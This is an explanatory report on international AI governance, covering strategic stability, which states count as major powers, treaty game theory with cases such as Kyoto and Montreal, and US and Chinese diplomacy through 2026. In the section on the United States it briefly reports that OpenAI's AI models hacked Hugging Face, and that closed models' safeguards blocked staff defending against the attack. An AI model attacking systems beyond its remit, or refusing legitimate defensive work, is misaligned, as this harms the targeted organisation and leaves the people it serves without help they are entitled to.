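# Major powers in international AI governance, and what governance can do for strategic stability

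## What strategic stability means and who counts as a major power

International AI governance consists of the declarations, standards, information exchanges, treaties and institutions through which states jointly shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. It depends on a few states. The United States and China have most of the computing hardware and most of the leading developers, and the United States and Russia own more than four-fifths of the world's usable nuclear warheads, so a rule that these governments reject may have little effect however many others sign it. Rivalry among them is also dangerous, because a government that expects to fall behind in AI may rush its developers past safety checks, sabotage a competitor or, in the worst case, go to war. Nuclear weapons specialists have long used the term "strategic stability" for a situation in which rivals feel little pressure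 of this kind. In 2026 Washington and Beijing adopted the term but gave it a rather different meaning.

### The forms that governance takes

The forms differ mainly in how binding they are. A declaration records shared views and creates no duty that a court or an inspector could enforce. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most advanced AI models could do serious and even catastrophic harm. A technical standard is more specific. It sets out procedures that firms may adopt and that customers or regulators may later require. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in 2023, describes how an organization should manage the AI it builds or uses.

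Governments can also promise to share information. Since the Washington summit of September 2026, the United States and China have agreed in principle to explore a mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, although its scope and operation remain unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Institutions give such work a permanent staff or membership. In August 2025, for example, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI's risks and opportunities.

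The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, obliges the parties that ratify it to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Arms control treaties can go much further. New START, the US–Russian treaty of 2010, capped each side's deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 and let each side inspect the other's bases. It expired in February 2026 with no successor (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026). No AI agreement yet combines numerical limits with inspections.

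Binding agreements take years to conclude, and AI changes quickly by comparison. Diplomats negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention for over a decade, and it entered into force in April 1997, more than four years after it opened for signature. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that new global AI computing capacity was doubling every nine months. Epoch AI's *AI chips* explains that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, a rate that would bring a roughly fortyfold increase in four years. The capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, grew faster still, by 4.6 times in a year. These figures measure hardware, which is only one ingredient of ability, but more of it lets developers train larger models and run more of them. If a treaty requires inspection of every model whose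 training takes more than a fixed number of arithmetic operations, then by the time it enters into force, that threshold may cover dozens of ordinary products, or miss a dangerous model that a more efficient method can train with fewer operations.

### Strategic stability in the nuclear sense

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin started from the observation that enemies can share interests. Neither side wants an accidental war or wants to pay for weapons that don't make it safer. They argued that arms control should make war less likely, limit its scope and violence if it occurs, and reduce the cost of preparing for it. Disarmament might or might not serve these aims. In *The Future of Arms Control*, an article from the same year, Schelling wrote that it was unclear whether arms control would even reduce the level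 of armament.

Whether weapons could survive an attack mattered more. A government can wait before responding if its missiles would survive a first strike. Otherwise, it has to consider firing them early. This reasoning led to the idea that the superpowers would become less likely to fight if they protected their weapons for retaliation. *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson, 2019) traces that idea through the history of Cold War strategy.

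The usual definition of strategic stability, which grew out of this work, has two parts. Crisis stability concerns the temptation to strike first during a confrontation, and arms-race stability concerns the pressure to build more or faster because a rival does.

A simple calculation shows why a state might be tempted to strike first. Let F be the damage it expects if it strikes first, S the larger damage it expects if the enemy does, and p the probability that the enemy is about to strike. If waiting does no harm when no attack comes, the expected damage from waiting is p × S, while the expected damage from striking first is F whether or not the enemy was about to attack. Striking first therefore looks better once p exceeds F/S. When both sides have well-protected arsenals, a first strike gains little. F might be 90 where S is 100, so a government would have to be more than 90 percent sure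 of an attack before it struck. If a first strike could destroy most of the enemy's missiles, F might fall to 30, and the threshold would fall to 30 percent. These numbers are invented and real leaders do not decide this way, but the example shows the direction of the effect. Each government also knows that the other is making the same calculation, which raises its own estimate of p. Schelling called this the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack".

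In *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, the nuclear policy scholar Acton (2013) argues that crisis instability and arms-race instability are one phenomenon on different timescales. A state that fears a nuclear first strike can fire within minutes or hours, put its forces on alert within days, move existing weapons within months, or build new ones over years. Acton's example of a slower response is the Soviet deployment of missiles to Cuba. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev sent them partly because he learned early in 1962 that the United States had examined a plan for a first strike the previous summer. Washington saw the move as aggression, and it set off the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War.

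Critics have long objected that wars start from political quarrels and that the technical features of arsenals explain little. Acton accepts the premise but replies that strategic stability was never a theory of why wars begin, only the view that once relations have broken down, for whatever reason, it is better that nobody feels pressed to shoot first. He also concedes that Cold War analysts modeled what they could quantify, such as silo hardness and missile accuracy, and neglected bad advice, misperception and poor communication. That omission seems important for AI, which could affect the information leaders receive as well as the weapons they command. Acton would also extend the concept beyond nuclear arsenals to any conventional weapon able to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces.

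### The diplomatic phrase of 2026

In US–China diplomacy, the term now has a far broader meaning. When Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Beijing on May 14, 2026, he proposed that the two countries build "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", and the White House adopted the wording. *A new vision of China-U.S. relations* (Teng, 2026) describes the Chinese Foreign Ministry's explanation of the phrase, which has four elements: cooperation as the mainstay, competition within proper limits, manageable differences and a peace that both sides can expect. None of them concerns missiles or first strikes. This vision is to guide relations for three years and beyond, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat expounds on new vision of China-U.S. relations* (2026).

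The United States and China also mean somewhat different things by strategic stability. *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compared their accounts of the summit and found that the White House tied the phrase to "fairness and reciprocity" and presented it alongside trade deals, while China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, tied it to respect for China's "core interests". Taiwan is central to those interests, but the White House fact sheet did not mention it. *The Deal Beijing Offered Trump*, from Tracking People's Daily, reports that Chinese scholars would extend the term further, to economics, technology, supply chains and global governance.

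This is a considerable change from 2013, when Acton described a Chinese debate in which many writers denied that strategic stability applied to the two countries at all, because the concept presupposed a balance of power that did not exist between them. Beijing's satisfaction in 2026 comes partly from that history, because the phrase now implies recognition as an equal. Its practical effect is less clear. Xi repeated it in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after the Trump administration announced new restrictions on Chinese companies' use of American AI chips in overseas data centers. Competition over hardware can intensify while the relationship carries this label, and the label alone does not show whether either side has less reason to strike first or to race.

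### Who counts as a major power

Absent states matter partly because of what economists call externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people who had no part in the decision behind them. If criminals use a model from one country to attack hospitals in another, the hospitals bear a cost that the developer has little reason to consider.

Free riding means benefiting from what others provide without contributing to it. A state outside an agreement on safer AI still benefits when the members reduce risks, and it can sell the products they have given up.

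A major power is a state whose absence would defeat an agreement's purpose, because of its AI capacity, its control of needed supplies or its armed forces. A small state that free rides may do the others little harm. A large market can add to a state's influence, since foreign firms will often change a product rather than lose the customers.

AI capacity starts with compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI. The most recent estimate, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs records and domestic production data. It finds that since 2022, 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Other estimates of China's share range from 5 to 15 percent. An earlier Epoch AI survey of large computing clusters put it at 15 percent in May 2025. Measured by ownership, it was just over 5 percent at the end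 of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, but that estimate leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own Chinese data as a lower bound because so much of the country's computing infrastructure is opaque. The American lead is large on every one of these measures, but nobody outside China knows the exact Chinese share.

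The evidence for Europe is thinner. A chart in MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter that draws on Epoch's data, puts the EU's share at less than 5 percent. Ownership is also more concentrated than the geographic split suggests. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so the US government's influence in any agreement depends partly on what it can make those firms do.

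Counts of models show a narrower gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and five from South Korea, which ranked third. But Epoch's staff choose the entries by hand, and a model can qualify through historical significance or citations without being a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest general capability so far. The counts are therefore weak evidence of which country leads in frontier models.

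Control over the supply of AI chips is a different kind of power. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip, and Taiwan had 70 percent of the world market for contract chipmaking in 2025, according to The Asset's *AI rewires trade*. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only commercial seller of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. China has its own chipmaker, Huawei, but Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips.

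SIPRI estimates that military stockpiles held about 9,745 nuclear warheads in January 2026, 83 percent of them in Russia and the United States. China's arsenal is growing fastest. India has an estimated 190 warheads and the world's fifth-largest military budget, according to Vision IAS's *Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) Yearbook 2026 Released* (2026).

| | Share of AI compute | Notable models, 2025 | Place in the chip supply | Nuclear warheads |
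|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 50 | Nvidia, source of over 60% of world AI compute | About 4,000 |
| China | About 10% | 30 | Huawei, far behind Nvidia | About 620 |
| Russia | No separate estimate | No figure | No leading-edge production | About 4,000 |
| European Union | Under 5% | 1 (France) | ASML, in the Netherlands | France only |
| United Kingdom | No separate estimate | 1 | Chip designs (Arm) | Yes, total unpublished |
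| India | No separate estimate | No figure | No leading-edge production | About 190 |
| Taiwan | No separate estimate | No figure | Almost every leading AI chip | None |
| Netherlands | Within the EU share | No figure | All extreme-ultraviolet machines | None of its own |

An agreement's purpose determines which of these states it needs. A limit on training the largest models would fail if either the United States or China stayed out, but it would probably last for some years without the other states in the table. If the parties planned to enforce that limit by controlling who gets chips, they would also need Taiwan and the Netherlands, though neither has nuclear weapons or a large share of the world's compute. Including Taiwan would be difficult because it is not a member of the United Nations and cannot join most treaties.

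How much a country matters depends on the kind of agreement. Russia has little AI hardware, but a pledge to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions would be nearly worthless without Russia. India and Pakistan matter to such a pledge too. SIPRI reports that during their brief conflict in May 2025, India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that are likely to have nuclear-related roles. For safety rules on commercial products, the EU matters far more than its compute suggests, because few large developers would willingly give up a market of some 450 million people. India, with more than 1.4 billion people, could gain similar leverage. The United Kingdom is the hardest to place. It has nuclear weapons, capable researchers and a record of convening other countries, including at Bletchley. Its absence would weaken many agreements, but outside the nuclear field it is difficult to name one that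 would collapse without it.

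## What an agreement loses when a major power stays out

An agreement binds only the states that join it. If a major power stays out, its AI work continues as before, and some of the work that the members restrict may move to that country. The members may fall behind the outsider commercially or militarily, and they will know less about what it is doing. Economists have studied these losses mainly in environmental treaties. The history of those treaties and of two arms agreements gives some idea of when a smaller group can succeed without the outsider.

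### Activity, advantage and information

In a purely illustrative case, two powers each run an independent 10 percent risk of a serious AI accident that would harm both. The chance of at least one accident is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 19 percent. If one power cuts its risk to 1 percent and the other changes nothing, the combined risk falls to 10.9 percent. If both make the cut, it falls to 2.0 percent. The careful power cannot bring the total below 10 percent on its own, even by giving up AI altogether. Still, its caution removes 8.1 percentage points, almost as many as the 8.9 that the other power's caution would remove. In this example, an agreement loses about half its benefit when one power stays out, which is a serious loss, but the agreement is still worth having.

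The outsider's risk may not stay the same, however, partly because of displacement, the movement of restricted activity from states inside an agreement to states outside it. Firms might relocate, or customers might turn to foreign suppliers. If states with 40 percent of the world's activity join and stop all of it, but half of what they stop reappears abroad, the net cut is 20 percent. The work might also pass to people who take less care. In the example of the two powers, if the member's riskiest projects move to the other country and raise the risk there from 10 percent to more than about 18 percent, the combined risk exceeds the original 19 percent, and the agreement has made both countries less safe.

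Economic models of climate policy usually find that 5 to 20 percent of the emissions members cut reappear elsewhere, so one-half is probably a pessimistic figure for that field. There seems to be no comparable estimate for AI. A developer can rent computers in another country without moving its staff, which makes AI easier to displace than steelmaking. But somebody has to build the data centers first, and in Britain some projects face waits of fifteen years for a grid connection, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Displacement might therefore be slow unless the outsider had spare capacity.

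An agreement can put its members at a disadvantage even if no AI activity moves to the country that stays out. A country that limits its military AI while a rival does not may be weaker in a war, and its companies may lose customers to less restricted competitors. Chatham House, a research institute in London, considers binding coordination on many aspects of AI governance close to impossible at present, partly because geopolitical rivals cannot trust each other to keep to limits on military capabilities. Fear of disadvantage can persuade a legislature to reject a treaty even when that fear is exaggerated.

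An agreement also loses information when a major power stays out, and that loss is harder to measure. Members may have to report accidents to one another or open facilities to inspectors, but an outsider has no such duty. The Soviet government announced the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 only after monitors at a Swedish power station detected radiation two days after the accident. A serious AI accident might leave no trace abroad. Other governments would then miss a warning about a fault that their own systems might share, or they might assume that a silent rival was further ahead than it was.

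Britain faces a similar problem with companies from an allied country. Its AI Security Institute depends on developers' cooperation to test frontier models. In 2026, the American developer Anthropic reportedly withheld its latest model from the institute (The Business Times, *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*).

### Why treaties tend to stay small

There is no world government to make states keep their promises. An injured state can take an offender to the International Court of Justice but, as the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) explains, nobody can make the offender defend itself there or accept a punishment. Economists therefore look for "self-enforcing" treaties, which no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

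The economist Scott Barrett developed the best-known theory of such treaties. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) uses a prisoners' dilemma with many players. Each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the others do, although all would gain if everyone cooperated.

In a model with ten equal states, each state that shows restraint gives up 2.5 and brings a benefit of 1 to every state, itself included. A state that shows restraint alone gives up 2.5 for a benefit of 1, so it loses 1.5 and has no reason to do it. If all ten show restraint, each receives 10 and gives up 2.5, for a net gain of 7.5.

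Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) describe a later, three-stage version of the treaty game. States first decide whether to join. The members then choose together what benefits them most as a group, and the outsiders choose for themselves. Each act of restraint subtracts 2.5 from the group's combined payoff and adds 1 for each member, so the group gains from restraint only if it has at least three members.

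| Members | Each member's net gain | Each outsider's gain | What a member would get by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0, since restraint does not pay | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 7.5 | No outsiders | 9 |

An agreement among three members is stable because if one leaves, the other two have no reason to continue, and the leaver's gain falls from 0.5 to zero. If one of four members leaves, the remaining three continue. The leaver then receives 3 from their restraint without restraining itself, which is better than the 1.5 it had as a member. So the fourth leaves, and for the same reason none of the seven outsiders joins the three. In general, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number greater than the cost divided by the benefit, which here is 2.5 divided by 1.

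The three-member treaty produces a combined gain of 22.5 for the ten states, compared with 75 if all of them showed restraint. Most of the gain goes to the seven states outside the treaty.

A higher cost of restraint can produce a larger treaty. If restraint cost each state 9.5, all ten would stay, because if any one left, restraint would no longer be worthwhile for the other nine. But each would gain only 0.5. Barrett found that three countries are too many for a self-enforcing agreement on some problems, while even 200 are few enough on others. Full membership, however, tends to be possible when there is little to gain from it. An earlier paper, *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett 1994), reached a similarly pessimistic conclusion with two models, one of which let states interact repeatedly.

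Real treaties are larger than the example suggests. Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* puts the average environmental agreement at 25 members. That is weak evidence against the theory, since many large treaties require little that their members would not have done anyway. Experiments are better evidence against it. According to the Bochum slides, many people in laboratory versions of the game will cooperate if others do, contrary to the theory's predictions. Some later models also allow larger groups. Every state may stay in if one state's departure would lead the others to accept only a short-term agreement, under which nobody invests much.

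Negotiators can try to solve this problem with a minimum participation rule, which brings a treaty into force only when named states, or enough states, have joined. If the ten states agree that nobody has to act until all ten have ratified, a state that refuses gets nothing, while one that joins gets 7.5, so each has a reason to join. But if nine have ratified and one holds out, the nine could waive the rule and gain 6.5 each. If the tenth expects them to do so, it will stay out and get 9. The rule works only if the other states would prefer no treaty to one that leaves a state out.

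Bargaining changes when activity is divided unequally among states. Suppose one state has 55 percent of the activity and the other nine have 5 percent each, while every tenth of world activity still costs 2.5 to give up and brings 1 to each state. If the nine small states held together, each would gain 3.25, but more than half the problem would remain. If the large state joined them, it would bear a cost of 13.75 for a benefit of 10, a net loss of 3.75. It would gain 4.5 from the others' efforts by staying out, so it would want at least 8.25 in compensation to join. The nine could easily afford that, because its entry would bring them a combined 49.5. A large absent state therefore has a strong bargaining position, and a treaty without payments or penalties may never attract it.

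A large state may also have more to lose from the problem itself. If it gained 3 from each tenth of activity it gave up and lost 2.5, it would show restraint without any treaty. Whether the United States and China are in this position depends on how their governments judge the danger from their own AI systems, and on how much they think they would lose relative to each other by showing restraint.

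The model also assumes that each restraining state adds the same amount, which is wrong for some problems. Smallpox eradication brought its full benefit only when the last infected country had stopped transmission. If the ten states received 10 each when all showed restraint and nothing otherwise, no member would want to leave, because leaving would turn a net gain of 7.5 into zero. An agreement never to build some catastrophic capability might resemble this case. It would fail if one state able to build the capability stayed out, but every state that believed in the danger would have a good reason to join, which a government that doubted the danger would lack.

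### The record of four treaties

When a treaty leaves some countries' activity uncovered, other countries may reject it, as the United States did with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. In the protocol's first period, according to Harstad, 35 countries promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions by an average of 5 percent from 1990 levels. China and other developing countries had no targets. The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries in this way or seriously harmed the American economy, and President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001.

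Under its minimum participation rule, the Kyoto Protocol could take effect only after at least 55 parties had ratified it, including industrial countries responsible for 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Without the United States, which accounted for about 36 percent, the others could reach that threshold only if Russia joined, with its 17 percent. The rule was designed to ensure broad membership, but it gave Russia bargaining power once the United States stayed out. Russia waited until the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization, and then ratified in late 2004.

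The countries with Kyoto targets largely met them, partly because heavy industry collapsed in the former Soviet bloc. But world carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about half between 1990 and 2012. Some activity moved to countries without targets. Aichele and Felbermayr (2015) found in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* that countries with targets increased the carbon embodied in their imports from countries without them by about 8 percent. But growth in countries without targets, above all China, added far more to emissions than relocation did.

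The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, did much better. To take effect, it needed ratification by at least 11 states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption, a share that would have been hard to reach without the United States. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and later to stop exporting to them. Every UN member eventually joined.

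Barrett's example helps explain why such trade measures can work. When a treaty has more than three members, a state that leaves always gains 1.5, which is the cost of its own restraint minus the benefit it gets from that restraint. If it would lose more than 1.5 by being excluded from trade, it stays, and a treaty among all ten states can hold. The members must also be willing to carry out the threat, which is easier when the treaty already covers most of the market.

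Montreal had other advantages that make it an uncertain guide to AI. Chemical companies could develop substitutes, wealthy members paid poorer ones to switch, and the US government estimated that the country would benefit from cutting its own use even if nobody else did. A group of states that tried to apply the same pressure to the United States over AI would also be threatening to cut off its own main supplier, because American companies own most of the world's AI compute.

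The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has a much stricter participation rule. It lists 44 states with nuclear reactors and cannot enter into force until all of them ratify. This means no state has to accept the ban while a listed rival remains free to test, but it also gives each of the 44 a veto. The treaty has more than 170 ratifications but is still not in force because nine listed states are missing, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. India, which never signed, objected in 1996 to being on the list.

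The treaty has still had some effect. Its organization runs a worldwide network of seismic and other sensors, which detected all six North Korean nuclear tests, and no other state openly carried out a nuclear explosive test between 1999 and 2025. But states cannot demand inspections on one another's territory until the treaty enters into force. Sensors outside a country can detect a large underground explosion fairly well, but they are much less able to settle a dispute about a very small one, which is where inspectors would be most useful.

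The campaigners and governments behind the 1997 landmine ban chose a low threshold of 40 ratifications, from any countries. The treaty took effect in March 1999 without the United States, Russia, China, India or Pakistan. Members destroyed tens of millions of mines, and legal trade in them almost stopped. Recorded casualties fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013. Even the United States, which never joined, largely stopped using antipersonnel mines for many years.

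The war in Ukraine showed the weakness of a landmine ban that major powers had not joined. Russia used landmines on a large scale after it invaded in 2022, and the United States supplied some to Ukraine in 2024. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, then left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026. Their governments argued that they could not give up a defensive weapon that Russia was free to use. About 160 states remain members. The ban could spread without the major powers while mines seemed to have little military use, but once that judgment changed, it lost the members most exposed to a major power outside the treaty.

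### What others can do without Washington or Beijing

Middle powers, influential countries that lack the weight of the United States or China, can at least agree on texts. In November 2025, G20 leaders in Johannesburg adopted a declaration that treated AI mainly as a tool for development. The United States took no part, as the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* notes. The declaration shows that other large economies will discuss AI without the United States, but it did not restrict any developer. The G20 works by consensus, according to The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, so attending lets the United States block agreements that it could not block by staying away.

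Testing is more promising for such a coalition because it depends more on expertise than on owning chips. The American government's AI testing center receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Several middle powers could pool their testers, share reports of accidents and attacks, and buy AI only from companies that submit to testing. They could do all this without American or Chinese permission if they had access to the models.

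A group that includes the United States and leaves out China could do much more. At the G7 summit in June 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition on AI, and Canada supported the idea. But The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* notes that the Trump administration's willingness to act alone against AI companies could undermine such a coalition. The G7 countries also made commitments on child safety, including joint measures against AI-generated sexual abuse material, and discussed sharing information about incidents, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

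Because the United States leads in compute, an agreement it led could cover most of the activity on its first day. At present, Washington's absence would therefore leave a larger gap than Beijing's in most rules on AI development. The comparison is less useful for military rules, because neither country is likely to accept limits that leave the other free, however unequal their hardware.

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the climate economist William Nordhaus proposed a way for a partial group to gain members. He modeled 15 regions that could join a club by adopting a minimum carbon price. Members would charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Without the tariff, he found no stable group that did much more than countries would do on their own. A tariff of a few percent brought in most regions when the required carbon price was modest, but even 10 percent did not bring in every region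 at $100 a ton, the highest price he tried.

An AI club would need a benefit it could keep from outsiders. It might offer members early warning of dangerous flaws, help against cyberattacks, mutual recognition of safety tests or easier access to each other's markets. Chips and the strongest models would be even more attractive, but their supply depends heavily on American companies and export controls. A club of middle powers might attract other middle powers and some companies, but it is hard to see what it could withhold that would change American policy, and the United States could easily retaliate against its members.

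The European Union has a different source of influence, its market. Companies adopt EU rules worldwide because they want access to that market and find it expensive to make two versions of a product, a pattern the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect". The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models on the European market wherever their developers are based. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. If an American company tests a model for European customers, people elsewhere benefit too.

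The EU's AI Act has the most influence on products outside Europe when a company cannot easily separate its European product from the rest. Some companies can, as Meta did in 2024 when it declined to offer its new Llama models that handle images in the EU, citing uncertainty about regulation. The Act also exempts AI used solely for military, defense or national security purposes, and market rules have little effect on a system that a developer never sells. The EU can probably obtain better documentation and testing of commercial models without help from the US or China, but it cannot limit either country's military programs or stop a developer from using a powerful model privately to build the next one.

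That last danger is the main concern behind the newest middle-power proposal. On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI systems were approaching the point where they could improve themselves without human direction. Britain holds the G20 presidency for 2027, and he wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" at its summit in that city. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. Finally, AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

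These are headings for a negotiation, and the British government has not yet said what a signatory would have to do. It promised that the AI Security Institute would publish proposed standards before the Miami summit in December 2026. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico, describes two steps that some British officials have in mind. They would start with technical standards that AI companies could largely supervise themselves, followed by a formal global agreement, which the United States, China or both would probably resist. One official spoke of something like a "coalition of the willing", although, according to the same account, Burnham will need American and Chinese approval for the compact. These are rather different plans, because a coalition can start with whichever countries agree, while a G20 text needs the agreement of every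 member.

Britain has some qualifications for the role. Burnham presents it as an "honest broker" with good relations in Brussels, Washington and Beijing (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham wants the UK to use its G20 presidency*, 2026), and he has offered other countries the institute's expertise. But Britain has little to bargain with. It intends to seek international agreement before passing a dedicated AI law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026), so it has no domestic rule that foreign companies must meet and other governments could copy. Its record on joint texts is mixed. In February 2025, citing concerns about national security and global governance, it refused to sign the Paris summit's statement on AI, which France, China and India had all signed (Full Fact, *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility*, 2025).

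Timing is another difficulty. The Manchester summit will take place on November 27–28, 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, and Burnham told lawmakers that the world could not wait that long to act. The United States will host the G20 in Miami, and in September all G20 members backed its preference for existing regulators over new AI watchdogs. A former British G20 negotiator told Politico that he expected detailed talks only in 2027.

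Without Washington, a Manchester agreement could still produce a common method for testing models and a shared record of incidents, and it could give smaller governments expertise they lack. American companies might cooperate, since several already ask for more oversight, but they could stop when cooperation became expensive. Without Beijing, the same standards could govern much of the American industry if Washington supported them, but not Chinese developers that didn't need the members' markets. If both stayed out, the agreement would have no authority over the companies closest to building the self-improving systems that Burnham fears.

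## What the United States, China and Russia want, and what they have signed

The United States, China and Russia all treat AI as a source of military and economic power, and each is reluctant to let foreigners decide how it may use that power. The United States has a lead to protect, while China is trying to catch up and has a following among developing countries that it wants to keep. Russia has thousands of nuclear warheads but very little AI industry. All three have still accepted some international texts on AI, and their record since 2023 helps test what their leaders claim to want.

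### The United States

Three days after returning to office in January 2025, Donald Trump signed an executive order that made "global AI dominance" the aim of American policy. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, his administration complained that international bodies had promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, or had come under the influence of Chinese companies. It wanted to sell American chips and models to allies and to enforce export controls on rivals more strictly. In February 2026, the United States voted against appointing the UN's scientific panel on AI.

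The administration also pressed this view as host of the G20. Just before ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on September 1, 2026, a White House official said that Washington would urge members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI. The Next Web pointed out that Washington was asking other governments not to create institutions that could write rules, rather than proposing rules it preferred. Canada signaled that it would argue for balancing innovation and public safety.

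The G20 ministers gave the United States most of what it wanted. In *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), they aim to apply each sector's existing rules where appropriate, to regulate further only where existing law has gaps, and to consider the drawbacks of delaying a technology when they decide how to regulate it. International cooperation is to be voluntary. In a longer statement adopted at the same meeting, they called on members to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing technology. But both texts leave room for international discussions, and neither includes a promise not to create new international bodies, so a government could later join a new AI agency without breaking its word.

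Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that all 20 countries had agreed, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). Those 20 cannot have been the group's full membership, because the Trump administration had declined to invite South Africa to this year's meetings, a decision that other members opposed (Business Standard's *G20 foreign ministers end Atlanta meeting without consensus on key issue*). Language about national sovereignty suits China, but its agreement was probably more than a formality, because it was evidently willing to object in public to texts it disliked. In the same week, it accepted only part of a separate statement by G20 finance ministers because it objected to passages on trade imbalances and debt, as MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026) reports.

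American officials are more open to agreements on particular dangers. In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly his administration would develop an AI system to help verify the ban on biological weapons. In May 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished. In June 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain frontier models before release. The order rejects mandatory licensing.

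The contrast was sharpest in September 2026, when Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and, in the same week, Bessent proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, took this as a sign that the administration's public posture and private diplomacy do not fully line up. The two may be easier to reconcile than that suggests, because a notification arrangement between two governments would create no agency, give no third country a vote and leave American companies free to build what they like.

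Pressure for something stronger comes partly from the AI industry. In the summer of 2026, AI models belonging to the American developer OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) reported in July that employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories had called on Washington to help control the pace of AI development. In September the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic addressed the UN Security Council. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted governments to start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and later a global alert system. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. He also said his company had slowed its own development before and would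 do so again, which weakens the usual claim that no developer can risk pausing.

Governments have some reason to discount this advice. As Roytburg notes, a few rich companies can most easily afford extensive testing and verification, and OpenAI and Anthropic both sell closed models, which customers can use but not download. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the Security Council that when his staff tried to use closed American models against the attack, the models' safeguards blocked them. They defended themselves with an open Chinese model instead. He considers the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries a bigger danger than its power.

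In a 2025 Gallup survey, about 80 percent of Americans wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if those rules slowed development, but this is weak evidence that they will vote on the issue. Trump again opposed global regulation of AI at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, shortly after his party suffered setbacks in the midterm elections (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). So far the incidents and the lobbying have led to voluntary testing and talks with Beijing, but not to American support for an international regulator.

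### Treasury, Commerce and the chips

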